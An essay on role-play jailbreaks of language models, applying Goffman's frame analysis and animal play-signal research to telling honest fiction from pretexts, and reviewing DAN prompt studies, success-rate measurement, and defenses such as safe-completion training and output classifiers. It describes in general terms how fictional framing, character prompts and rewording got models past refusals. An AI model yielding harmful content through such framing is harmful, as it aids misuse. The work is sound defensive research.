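# Recognizing play, pretense and frame shifts as a defense against role-play jailbreaks

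## Role-play jailbreaks and the idea of a frame

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train them to continue text, using a very large body of writing, and then to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attack in which the attacker takes a prompt P that the model would refuse and submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P.

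Some modifications are technical, such as encoding the request in a form the model can read, but role-play jailbreaks need only ordinary language. The user gives the model a character to play, often one who ignores all rules, or asks for a story in which somebody explains the forbidden thing. Other users put the question as a hypothetical, set up a game in which answering is a move, or pass the request off as a joke. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families and puts all these tactics in the same one, along with requests that pose as academic research or a controlled experiment.

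Any of these forms is a pretext if the user wants the answer for real use. Novelists, gamers and people who are joking around send very similar requests, but theirs are honest fiction, meaning that they want the story, role or joke itself. A model that refused every request with a character or a plot in it would be safe from role-play jailbreaks, but it would be useless to all of these people. Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request over-refusal, and they have to weigh the benefits of any defense against the over-refusal it causes.

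### One lock, four requests

Suppose someone wants to open a brass padlock on a storage unit and has no key. Suppose also that the developer has trained the model not to explain how to open a lock that may belong to somebody else. The stakes are low, and many real chatbots would answer, but the padlock stands in for subjects where an answer could do serious harm.

In the direct request, the user names the padlock and asks how to open it. In the pretext story, the user asks for a tale in which an old burglar teaches an apprentice to open the same make of padlock, and wants the lesson to be complete and correct. In the joke, the user claims a perfectly innocent interest in other people's storage units and asks for the method as a bit of fun. In the honest heist scene, a writer wants two thieves at the unit at night, one of them working on the padlock while a guard's torch comes closer. This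 scene needs tension but no working method. If the thief does something that would never open a real padlock, hardly any reader will notice and the writer loses nothing. The same mistake in the pretext story would leave the user without the working method, which was all they wanted.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes each prompt as a goal G, what the prompt asks for, and a framing F, how the user presents it. The direct request and the pretext story share the same goal. The goal fixes a list of payoffs, v, one for each consideration that bears on answering, and the framing sets their weights, ω(F). The paper hypothesizes that the model complies when the weighted sum ω(F)·v exceeds a learned threshold U. A new framing changes the weights but not v, so the model can refuse a goal in one framing and answer it in another. The formula comes from research on how wording sways people, where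 the standard example is that a treatment with "90% survival" sounds better than one with "10% mortality".

The notation fits the padlock story well and the heist scene less well. The padlock story is a pretext, so it differs from the direct request only in F. The heist scene also differs in G, because the writer is asking for suspense. The two stories may still look nearly alike on the page, so a model that attends to the surface of a prompt will treat the pretext as closer to the heist scene, although in substance it is closer to the direct request.

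### How researchers count successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge rates the model's answer as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another model. In practice many studies count requests instead of single attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version like this:

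ASR = (number of requests for which at least one of up to K responses passes the judge) / n

Here n is the number of harmful requests in the test and K is the most responses an attacker may collect for each. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the attack is no more likely to work on any single attempt.

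The choice of judge matters even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using fifty harmful requests. One attack placed each request in a science-fiction scenario. Its success rate was 66% according to a keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It was 0% on all three models according to a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and 37% according to a larger language model that scored each answer for refusal, specificity and convincingness. Nobody labeled the answers by hand, so the study can't show which judge was right. But the keyword judge has an obvious weakness, because it would count the honest heist scene, which contains no refusal, as a successful attack.

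Changing the number of attempts could also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On one model, the science-fiction attack trailed an attack that kept rewording the request by 32 percentage points. When the researchers allowed five answers to each science-fiction prompt and cut back the search for rewordings, the science-fiction attack led by 50 points. In a separate test, they sent Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, each plain request a hundred times with no jailbreak. The language-model judge counted half of the requests as successes, though some of the output it accepted was incoherent. The success rate for a fictional frame is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the bare request under the same number of tries.

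Rewriting a harmful request as fiction can make it harmless, which makes it harder to judge whether an attack worked. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on detecting misuse, therefore counts an attack only if it evades the monitor and an automated rater finds the response harmful as an answer to the original request. A fictional pretext that produces a scene but no method does not count as a successful attack.

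### History: "Do Anything Now", 2022 to 2023

Role-play jailbreaks became widely known within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the best known, users told ChatGPT to play "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a character who supposedly didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. They first saw the basic DAN prompt on 8 January 2023, and it stopped spreading after October, probably because developers kept patching against it. Most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs, and almost four in five of the 803 accounts that shared them did so only once.

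Five of the prompts succeeded on at least 95% of attempts with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, about 71% of the prompts had fallen below a 10% success rate. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

Some of the study's high numbers have little to do with role play. When Shen and colleagues asked their forbidden questions plainly, five of the six models answered between 41% and 60% of them on average. Political lobbying was the most vulnerable subject, at 85.5%, and one of its forbidden questions was a request for campaign emails aimed at different groups of voters. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) objects to a similar finding by another team because such test prompts are often not harmful. With one jailbreak, GPT-3.5 even refused to write the campaign emails it would otherwise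 have written, because the character it was playing had other interests.

All the models in these tests are several generations old, so the jailbreaks' success rates are out of date, but one observation about the prompts themselves remains more relevant. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks fell close to ordinary prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to play a virtual character. They concluded that a filter relying on meaning alone would have trouble telling the two apart.

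### Two proposed causes

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a model that refuses a plain request may comply when the request is framed with a character or a plot. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. DAN included dense instructions for playing a part. Such instructions are harmless in themselves, and training penalizes a model for ignoring harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun in the character's voice, a refusal is also an unlikely continuation.

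The second cause is mismatched generalization. A model's general training covers far more varied material than its safety training, so the model can understand some forms of request that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' clearest example was a harmful request written in an encoding that GPT-4 could read. The request succeeded, presumably because the safety training had never included anything like it. They put DAN under the first cause, but a sufficiently unusual fictional form could plausibly work through the second as well.

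Their experiments used 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety tests. Without an attack, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. The most effective of the popular role-play prompts raised the figure to 75% for GPT-4 and 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but left Claude at zero. Another role-play prompt never worked on GPT-4 when the user typed it, but worked on 53% of the requests when the researchers put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. To check the first cause, they took an attack made up of rules for phrasing the answer and inverted the rules. With GPT-4, the original attack had worked on a quarter of the requests, and the inverted version worked on none.

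Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and they report that every role-play attack on it failed. However, their table shows a 9% success rate for one attack that combined a role with a rant. The model also refused a harmless control question placed in the same role-play prompts, so it seems to have learned to refuse a kind of framing, whatever the goal. The protection did not extend to other attacks, at least one of which succeeded for each of the 32 test prompts.

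If competing objectives are the cause, larger models will not fix the problem, because the conflict lies in what developers train for. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They could test their account only from outside, because the companies keep the models' training private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says that the reasons for such failures remain poorly understood. Even so, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the account, starting from mismatched generalization and testing whether attacks that a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

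### Goffman's vocabulary

Neither cause explains what a fictional frame is, or how an honest one differs from a false one. Sociology has terms for describing both. In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the Canadian-American sociologist Erving Goffman (1922–82) started from a question that people face in any situation, usually without putting it into words: "What is it that's going on here?" A frame is the shared understanding that answers this question. Persson (2019), in *Framing Social Interaction*, gives the example of two people holding hands, which means one thing between lovers and another during a manicure.

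The most basic frames are primary frameworks, which are either natural or social. Natural frameworks cover events that nobody steers, and social frameworks cover what people do on purpose. If a padlock is hanging open, the shackle may have rusted through, which is a natural explanation, or a thief may have opened it, which is a social one. Both explanations take the event at face value.

People can also transform an activity that already makes sense in this way. Goffman calls the transformation a key when all parties understand it. Two children who play-fight pattern their movements on a real fight, and both know they aren't really fighting. Goffman's list of keys includes make-believe, contests, ceremonies and technical redoings, such as rehearsals and demonstrations. It also includes regroundings, where someone does an ordinary job for unusual reasons, like a rich volunteer serving at a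 charity stall. Some keys leave more of the original activity intact than others. For example, a locksmith's demonstration really opens the lock, while nobody gets hurt in a stage duel.

The other kind of transformation is a fabrication, in which some people set out to give others a false belief about what is going on. Harrop, Gibbs and Carter (2013), in *The Pretence Awareness Contexts and Oscillating Nature of Coaching Frames*, explain that Goffman divides fabrications by whose interests they serve. A benign fabrication, such as a surprise party or a practical joke, serves the deceived person or at least does them no real harm. An exploitative one, such as a con, serves the private interests of the deceivers. Deception counts as a fabrication only if it concerns what activity is under way. A bluff at poker does not qualify, because everyone at the table has agreed to a game that includes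 bluffing.

Goffman called the cues that mark the edges of a frame brackets. *The Game Frame* (Deterding, 2009) describes them as signs of where and when a framed activity begins and ends. Examples include the rise and fall of a theater curtain and a pair of quotation marks. Goffman drew on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's idea of metacommunication, which means messages about how to take other messages. Brackets guard against misframing, such as mistaking a serious remark for a joke. *Alibis for Adult Play*, a study of how adults avoid embarrassment when they play, notes that brackets are most needed in unfamiliar kinds of play. A new kind of chatbot game is one such case, because it has no brackets that everybody knows.

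Frames can also be layered. Adding a layer is called upkeying, and removing one is called downkeying. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story has upkeyed once. If a character in that story writes a play, that adds a second layer. If the user then asks whether the trick in the play would work on a real padlock, the question removes both layers at once. People move between layers easily. Harrop and colleagues recount the sociologist Gary Alan Fine's observation that players of tabletop role-playing games switch from a character's speech to a question about the rules and back within a single sentence. Abrupt downkeying is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, because ordinary players do it too.

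### A fabrication presented as a key

A role-play jailbreak looks like a key, here a shared understanding that the activity is make-believe. The user asks for a story and the model writes one. But in the padlock example, the user plans to use the burglar's lesson on a real storage unit. Because the user has misled the model into treating the request as make-believe, the exchange is an exploitative fabrication.

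A jailbreaker wants the model to mistake something real for a performance, whereas a con artist usually wants the reverse, as when a fake bank inspector stages an inspection that the victim believes is real. The trick works in text because a correct instruction stays correct when a fictional burglar speaks it, unlike a stage punch, which actors pull. The downkeying can also happen later and in private, when the user copies out the useful lines. Davis (1975), in *Review Symposium*, a review of Goffman's book, observed that fabrications collapse more easily than keys because they depend on one side knowing more than the other. That weakness hardly matters to a jailbreaker, who can leave before anything exposes the deception.

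| Request about the padlock | What the user presents | What the user wants | In Goffman's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | A practical question | A working method | No transformation |
| Pretext story | A tale about a burglar's lesson | A working method | Exploitative fabrication that imitates a key |
| Joke | A bit of fun | A laugh, a method, or whichever comes | Key or fabrication, depending on the user |
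| Honest heist scene | A tense scene | A tense scene | Key |

Jokes are hard to classify because people sometimes half mean them, and a user may not have decided whether a request is serious until the answer arrives. Goffman's categories depend on what the parties intend and believe, but a model has only their words as evidence.

It is also unclear whether the model is deceived at all. A fabrication requires someone with a false belief. If the model mistakes the pretext story for honest fiction, the story is a fabrication, and recognizing frames better should help. But competing objectives could produce the same harmful answer in a model that detects the pretext, because its training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. In that case the deceived party, if there is one, is the developer, and getting better at detecting pretexts would help only if the model also acted on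 what it detected.

Much of the disagreement about defenses is over how much weight a model should give the frame. A developer could train a model to check the frame for signs of honest play, or to ignore it and judge only what the answer would contain. The model could also learn to play any part while keeping its own standards, or to treat every announcement of play as a claim that anyone can type.

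## The case for reading the signals that mark play

One defense against pretexts is to train a model to look for signs that the user is really playing, and to answer stories and jokes more freely when it finds them. This makes sense only if such signs exist, and the best evidence for them comes from research on animals and small children. Dogs play-fight without hurting each other, and toddlers join in when a parent pretends to drink from an empty cup. Neither can ask what is going on, so they must be picking it up from the other's behavior.

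### The nip and the bite

In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) describes visiting the Fleishhacker Zoo in San Francisco in January 1952 to find out whether animals recognize signals as signals. An animal that reacts automatically to a scent can't doubt it, but one that recognizes a signal as a signal can distrust it or send a false one. Bateson saw two young monkeys playing, with movements similar to those of a fight but not quite the same. It was obvious to him that they weren't fighting and that the monkeys knew it. He concluded that such play could happen only if the animals were exchanging signals that meant "this is play".

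The visit led to Bateson's 1955 essay "A Theory of Play and Fantasy", whose idea of a frame Goffman later took up. Bateson distinguishes several levels of communication. "The cat is on the mat" is about a cat. A remark that the word "cat" has no fur is about language. A remark that it was friendly of someone to mention where the cat was is about the relationship between the speakers, a level Bateson calls metacommunicative. Most metacommunication is implicit, and even animals without words can signal "this is play" to each other.

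A playful nip denotes a bite, and a bite denotes an attack. If the nip therefore denoted an attack too, the monkeys would fight. Bateson therefore expanded "this is play" into a statement that the players' present actions "do not denote what those actions for which they stand would denote". He compared this to a box containing the sentence "All statements within this frame are untrue". If that sentence is true, it must also be untrue, because it is in the box itself. If it is untrue, Bateson argued, everything else in the box must be true. He conceded that this last step is bad logic, because some statements can be untrue even if not all are, but he thought unconscious thinking doesn't distinguish "all" from "some". He also saw no reason to expect mammals to communicate as logicians would like.

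The nip matters more than the paradox for recognizing play. A nip is a bite with most of the force taken out, so an onlooker can go by the change in the act itself as well as any separate signal that announces play.

Bateson didn't think the play frame was secure. He reports that in the Andaman Islands, two sides make peace by letting each other strike ceremonial blows, but people sometimes mistake these for real ones and the ceremony turns into a battle. He also describes games built around the question "Is this play?", such as the hazing of new members. The padlock joke may be a game of this kind. What happens inside a frame can also have real effects. Bateson's example is a filmgoer who feels real terror when a spear seems to fly out of a 3D screen.

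### When dogs bow

Bateson reasoned from a single scene, while later researchers counted play signals. They have studied the play bow most closely, in which a dog drops onto its forelegs and keeps its rump in the air, sometimes wagging its tail or barking. Bekoff (1974), in *Social play and play-soliciting by infant Canids*, observed that young coyotes, beagles and wolves typically give a signal of this kind before they start to play and give more of them during play. They also repeat and exaggerate some of their movements.

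In *Play Signals as Punctuation*, Bekoff (1995) proposed that canids bow in the middle of a game to clarify what comes just before or after the bow. If so, bows should cluster around the actions that a partner could most easily mistake for real aggression. He chose to study bites with rapid side-to-side shaking of the head, which canids also use in fights and on prey. He analyzed films and notes of ten adult dogs and twelve hand-reared pups (four beagles, four wolves and four coyotes) between three and seven weeks old.

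The bows clustered around head-shaking bites. In dogs, 74% of bows came immediately before or after one, compared with 79% in wolves and 92% in coyotes. Ordinary bites, gentle mouthing and standing over the partner together accounted for about 15% of bows in dogs and wolves and 6% in coyotes. A larger share of head-shaking bites than of the other actions had a bow next to them, so the frequency of these bites alone doesn't explain the pattern.

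Coyote pups fight over rank much more than the others do, so a partner has more reason to expect a real attack. One dominant female tried forty times to get her brother to chase her or be chased, and succeeded only the one time she bowed first. This is roughly what one would expect if animals signal play more carefully when a misunderstanding is more likely.

However, the finding has not held up in older animals. Byosiere, Espinosa and Smuts (2016), in *Investigating the function of play bows in adult pet dogs*, recorded what both partners were doing immediately before and after each of 414 bows by 16 dogs. They never saw a head-shaking bite just before or after a bow, and bites of any kind made up only 6% of the behaviors they recorded. A pause usually came before a bow. Afterwards, the dog that had bowed often ran off with its partner chasing it, or the two moved together. Byosiere and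 colleagues concluded that adult dogs bow mainly to restart play after a pause.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Bekoff put littermate pups together in a small arena for fifteen minutes a day, while the pet dogs played outdoors and often chose their own partners. Age could matter too. Byosiere and colleagues cite earlier research in which head-shaking bites fell from 13% of puppies' attacking and self-handicapping moves at three to eight weeks to none after 27 weeks. But Bekoff's dogs included adults, and he reported that they did not differ from the infants. He pooled the two groups without saying how many observations came from each, so it is hard to judge how strong that evidence is.

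Both samples are smaller than their totals suggest. Bekoff watched the same few pairs of pups day after day. In the pet-dog study, one dog made 190 of the 414 bows, and four pairs accounted for three-quarters of them. An earlier, smaller analysis by Bekoff had found bows scattered at random.

A follow-up with older puppies settled only part of the dispute. In *Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies*, Byosiere, Espinosa and colleagues (2016) analyzed 136 bows by dogs aged two to five months and 69 by wolves up to about eight months old. Again, no head-shaking bite occurred immediately before or after a bow. The dog puppies bowed after pauses, as adult dogs do, and play increased afterwards. The young wolves' partners were no more active after a bow than before it. However, the wolves that bowed bit more often just before bowing than just after (13 times versus 7),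 so the researchers left Bekoff's explanation open for wolves.

A more basic doubt is whether the bow is a signal at all. Pellis and Pellis, whose 1996 hypothesis both of these studies tested, suggested that it might only be a good position from which to pounce or escape. Dogs that bowed were more likely to run away afterwards. But their partners hadn't been attacking them beforehand, and the running often led to a chase, so the bow looks more like an invitation than preparation for an escape.

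Dogs also seem to bow for an audience. The adult dogs could see each other during 409 of the 414 bows, but this is limited evidence because a dog about to pounce would be facing its partner anyway. The five exceptions are better evidence. In four of them the partner clearly wasn't looking, and in three of those the dog barked as it bowed. The only puppy to bow out of its partner's sight also barked. These are only four cases, but they fit an earlier finding by Horowitz that dogs try harder to get a playmate's attention the less attentive it is.

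Byosiere and colleagues report that Palagi and colleagues found that dogs often immediately copied another dog's bow or open-mouthed play face. Bouts with this mimicry lasted longer, and dogs that had known each other longest mimicked most. It isn't clear whether the mimicry prolongs play or whether dogs that already play well together mimic each other more.

Play also changes the actions themselves. Bekoff mentions earlier work in which young coyotes' bites to the body were shorter in play than in a fight. Stronger animals sometimes let weaker ones gain an advantage, which researchers call self-handicapping. In a pair of adult dogs, the one that holds back more also tends to bow more.

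The researchers disagree mostly about whether dogs bow around long pauses or around alarming bites. The two answers may be closer than they look, because both events leave a partner unsure whether the dogs are still playing. That is only a guess, since nobody measured the partner's uncertainty.

### How parents mark pretending and joking

Adults do something similar for small children. When mothers pretend to eat in front of a toddler, they add sound effects, move faster than when they really eat, and tend to look at the child before the act and smile after it. According to *What makes an act a pretense one*, pretend movements are often cut short, exaggerated or oddly timed. For instance, people pour faster from an imaginary bottle than from a real one.

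Hoicka (2016), in *Parents and toddlers distinguish joke, pretend and literal intentional contexts*, found that parents exaggerate the singsong speech adults use with infants both when they joke and when they pretend, and sometimes smile more. A bright voice can get a child's attention, but the child still has to work out what a parent means by holding a cup to their elbow.

Hoicka and Butcher (2015), *Parents Produce Explicit Cues That Help Toddlers Distinguish Joking and Pretending*, used a task close to this. Parents said the same sentences with different actions. While saying "I'm going to have a drink", a parent might drink from a cup, lift an empty cup to their mouth to pretend, or put a cup of water to their elbow as a joke. The first study had 25 parents with toddlers aged 16 to 20 months. The second had 40 parents with slightly older toddlers and used objects and labels, so a parent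 might say "This is a train" about a toy train, a hairband (pretending) or a plate (joking).

The researchers sorted parents' remarks into those that went along with the sentence and those that cast doubt on it. A parent pretending that a plastic envelope is a glove might ask whether it fits nicely, which accepts the pretense and builds on it. One parent joking about food said, "We don't eat on your forehead do we?" In both studies, parents voiced more disbelief when joking than when pretending, although the difference was borderline in the smaller study. They also voiced more disbelief when pretending than when they meant the sentence literally.

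The toddlers also behaved differently. In the first study, they performed the scripted pretend actions about five times in a two-minute session, but the joke actions less than once on average. Parents had modeled the joke actions less often too, about six times compared with more than ten, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. In the second study, toddlers performed 29 actions that treated the object as what the parent had called it within five seconds of the parent expressing disbelief, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

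The design has some problems. For the jokes, the researchers told parents to use the objects "the wrong way", which may have prompted the corrections, although parents in an earlier study corrected the jokes in a picture book without any such instruction. The joke and pretend objects also differed, so toddlers could have noticed on their own that a plate makes a poor train. In every condition, including the jokes, parents made more remarks that went along with the sentence than remarks that expressed doubt about it, so a single remark would be a poor guide to whether a parent was joking. The difference appears only in the balance of the two kinds of remark over many remarks.

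This research is closer to the chatbot problem than the work on dogs is, because some of the cues are words. In pretense, people follow a premise through. An imaginary glove, for example, has to fit someone's hand. Early jokes, as Hoicka and Butcher define them, simply break a convention, and parents often point out the break. Hoicka notes that a parent who says ducks moo tends to add that ducks don't say moo.

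### What a written prompt could show instead

Many of the signals that mark play disappear in writing. *This is Play* (Nachmanovitch, 2009) describes an experiment by the neurologist Katherine Rankin, who showed people two videos of a couple discussing a visit from the wife's relatives. The actors spoke the same words in both, but the husband was pleased in one and sarcastic in the other. People with damage to certain areas of the right brain couldn't tell the difference. Nachmanovitch compares the script alone to a dog's teeth without the wagging tail. A model reading a typed prompt also has only the words to go on.

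A prompt does contain other evidence, such as which details the user asks for. A longer exchange also shows how the user reacts to the answers. The play signals described above share four features that could have counterparts in text.

| Feature | In animals and parents | Possible counterpart in a padlock request |
|---|---|---|
| Players repeat the signal | Dogs bow during a game as well as before it | The user keeps coming back to the thieves and the guard |
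| The signal comes when there is room for doubt | Bows next to alarming bites (Bekoff) or after pauses (Byosiere and colleagues) | The user makes clear, when the thief reaches for the lock, that the method needn't work |
| The partner answers it | A bow draws another bow or a chase | The user picks up the model's turns in the plot |
| Players weaken or exaggerate the act | A nip replaces a bite, and an empty cup replaces a full one | The user is happy with a method that is vague, wrong or absurd |

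Repetition is the least useful of these signals on its own. The DAN prompts contained many instructions for playing the character, but their users still wanted the forbidden answer. It might help to check whether the fiction changes what the user is asking for. In the heist scene, the guard's approach determines how long the thief has and how much noise he can risk. In the pretext story, any two people could replace the old burglar and the apprentice without changing the lesson.

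The evidence on the timing of play signals is the most disputed. If Bekoff is right, a model might expect an honest writer to offer reassurance where the request sounds worst, but someone with a pretext has at least as much reason to do so. The pet-dog findings suggest looking instead at what happens after a pause. If the model stops to ask what the scene is for, a writer will probably talk about the scene, while someone who wants to get the lock open has to bring the conversation back to the lock.

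A model could actively look for the partner's answer. It might write a scene in which the thief's pick snaps just as the torch swings round. The writer may love this or find it a cliché, but will respond to the scene either way. The user with the pretext will complain that the padlock is still shut. This is only a small inconvenience to an honest user, who gets a scene instead of a refusal. But it works only if there is a second message, and in many jailbreaks the user asks for everything in the first.

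The most promising counterpart is the weakened act. A heist scene doesn't need a working method, but someone using the scene as a pretext does, so a model could check whether the request fits the needs of the scene or those of someone standing in front of a real lock. When the user insists that the burglar's lesson be complete and correct, nothing in the story explains why. Announcements of play are easy to fake because a user can add jokes and characters to a prompt and still get the method. Accepting a method that doesn't work is harder to fake, because the user would have to give up what the pretext was meant to obtain.

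The same test works for jokes. The parents' jokes depended on doing something the wrong way, and drinking from a cup the normal way isn't funny. Someone who asks for a joke about opening padlocks should be satisfied, or at least not feel cheated, if the model recommends singing to the lock until it opens. If the user laughs and then asks for the real method, the model learns more from that request than it could from the tone of the first message.

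One objection is that some honest writers want accurate details. A crime novelist may want a lock-picking scene to be correct because readers who pick locks as a hobby will write in about mistakes. The novelist's request would then depend on how a real lock opens rather than on what the story needs, so by this test it looks like a pretext. The model could still write the scene and leave the method vague, which would serve the novelist better than a refusal but not as well as the accurate scene. How often the test would misjudge honest writers depends on how many people who ask for fiction also want working detail, and we can't estimate that from the research on play.

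A model that checks whether a detail would help someone open a real padlock is already evaluating the content of its answer, but the frame can also indicate what else the user might want. If the model recognizes that the request is for a heist scene, it can write the suspense and leave out the instructions, whereas a model that treats the request only as a question about locks might refuse. Reading the frame is therefore useful even if the model never uses it to decide whether to include the dangerous details.

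All of this is an analogy, since none of the studies of dogs, wolves or parents involved a written prompt or a language model. The players were in the same place and could see each other, and many had played together before. They also mostly shared the aim of keeping the game going, which a jailbreaker doesn't share with the model.

A direct test would keep the fictional frame fixed and change only whether the requested details serve the scene or would help someone open a real lock. It would need real requests from writers, including some who want accuracy, and it would have to report how many of those requests the model wrongly treated as pretexts. Because jailbreaks and ordinary role-play prompts are so similar in meaning, the model would have to notice something as small as a request that the burglar character leave nothing out.

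## The case for judging the content and ignoring the frame

Recognizing play requires working out what the user wants. Another defense is to judge only what the answer would contain. If a fictional burglar's lesson explains how to open a real padlock, anyone who reads it can use it. An honest novelist who asks for an accurate lesson gets the same text a thief would, and publishing the novel makes that text available to thieves. On this view, the model should set a limit on what it will explain and keep to it whether the request comes as a practical question, a hypothetical or a bedtime story.

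A model also can't see who is typing. Thousands of people may send almost the same prompt, and the model has to give them all much the same reply. If one in a thousand people who ask for the burglar's lesson intends to use it, the model can't identify that person, but it can control how much the reply would help them. In the goal-and-framing notation, this amounts to holding the weights ω fixed, so that a new framing can no longer turn a refusal into an answer.

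Deceiving the model with a pretext would also matter less, because the model would leave out the working method whether or not it believed the burglar story.

### Training on the answer instead of the request

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of how badly guessing at intent can go. They sent o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, two prompts asking for the same electrical details about lighting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise, including recommended parts, but refused the one that asked more bluntly. Neither prompt had a character or a plot, and if a change of tone is enough to get the answer, a story may well be too.

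Researchers at OpenAI fault the way developers usually teach refusal. This training sorts prompts into those the model should answer and those it should refuse, so the model learns when to refuse but not what makes an answer dangerous. Their alternative, safe-completion, trains the model on the safety of its own output. OpenAI used it for GPT-5.

The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the written policy on its subject. It chooses a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A second model checks the results against the policy and throws out the unsafe ones. The model in training then learns from the remaining examples without seeing the policy text, so it has to learn to recall the rules.

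In the second stage, the model tries out answers and gets a reward for each one:

r = h · s

Here s is the safety score, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and h is the helpfulness score, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering a relevant alternative. Because the reward is the product of the two scores, any answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, burglary instructions with a safety score of 0 and a helpfulness score of 1 could have earned as much as a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.

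Some made-up values for the pretext story show where this pushes the model:

| Reply to the request for a burglar's lesson | h | s | h · s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story with the complete working method | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| A story with a few usable hints | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A story about the lesson with no working method | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The reply that tells the story but leaves out the method scores best, and the model doesn't have to decide whether the apprentice is a ruse. The same kind of reply would score even higher for the honest heist scene.

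OpenAI also changed what counts as unsafe. Under its earlier policy on wrongdoing, the test was whether a prompt sought advice or instructions, or came too close to doing so. The test is now whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, which Yuan and colleagues call meaningful facilitation. Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting can both do this, and troubleshooting would include helping the user who complains that the padlock is still shut. A question about the most effective strategies of car thieves now gets a broad overview of well-known methods.

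To test the approach, the researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and had a reasoning model grade four answers to each. GPT-5's reasoning model was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on openly malicious ones. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the researchers trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. There, safe-completion improved safety on the unclear prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, with a slight decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. This is roughly what one would expect if the method helps because the model doesn't have to guess the user's intent.

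GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of the pairs of answers and o3 in 32%.

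OpenAI tested its own models, mostly with its own graders, though the human reviewers reached similar conclusions. The bigger limitation for role-play jailbreaks is that OpenAI broke down the study's results by intent and subject, not by frame, so the improvement on fictional pretexts could be larger or smaller than these averages. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning model did about as well as o3 against known jailbreaks, which both nearly always resisted.

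Researchers still disagree about how much of the old refusal to keep. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that leaves unchanged which requests a model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive suggestions. Such a model might decline to write the burglar's lesson and explain why, while a safe-completion model could immediately write an acceptable version of the story.

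### A scene without the method

The heist scene can easily leave out the method. The thief's fingers are too cold to work properly, the guard's torch reaches the end of the row, and then the shackle drops open. The writer gets the scene they asked for, and nobody could use it to rob a storage unit.

The burglar's lesson takes more thought because the lesson is supposed to be the point, but a story about teaching can include much more than the technique. The old man can grumble about modern locks, rap the apprentice's knuckles and talk about the night the police caught him. The chapter can break off when he picks up his tools and resume with the lock lying open on the table. This gives someone who wanted a story about an old burglar what they asked for, without teaching anyone how to open a padlock.

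Both users get this reply, so misreading one of them does little harm. A model that relies on signs of play has to judge the user correctly, because it will give the method to a thief it mistakes for a novelist.

The model should probably say that it has left the method out. If it made up a false one without saying so, a novelist who cared about accuracy might print it. Safe-completion can reward this openness, since its measure of indirect helpfulness includes transparency about refusals. A short note after the scene would be enough, and a thief would learn from it only that the method is missing.

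### A second model that reads the answer

Training doesn't always work, so developers also run separate models, called classifiers, alongside the chatbot. An output classifier reads the answer, usually together with the request, and estimates how likely the answer is to break a policy. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer or cuts it off.

Checking the answer as well as the request works well for fiction. If a user asks for a story in which a burglar gives a lesson, a classifier that sees the answer can check whether the story contains a method, instead of guessing from the request. The classifier also doesn't have to follow the user's instructions to play a part, since they are addressed to the chatbot. It can still make mistakes, particularly if the answer is encoded or the method is spread thinly through a long chapter.

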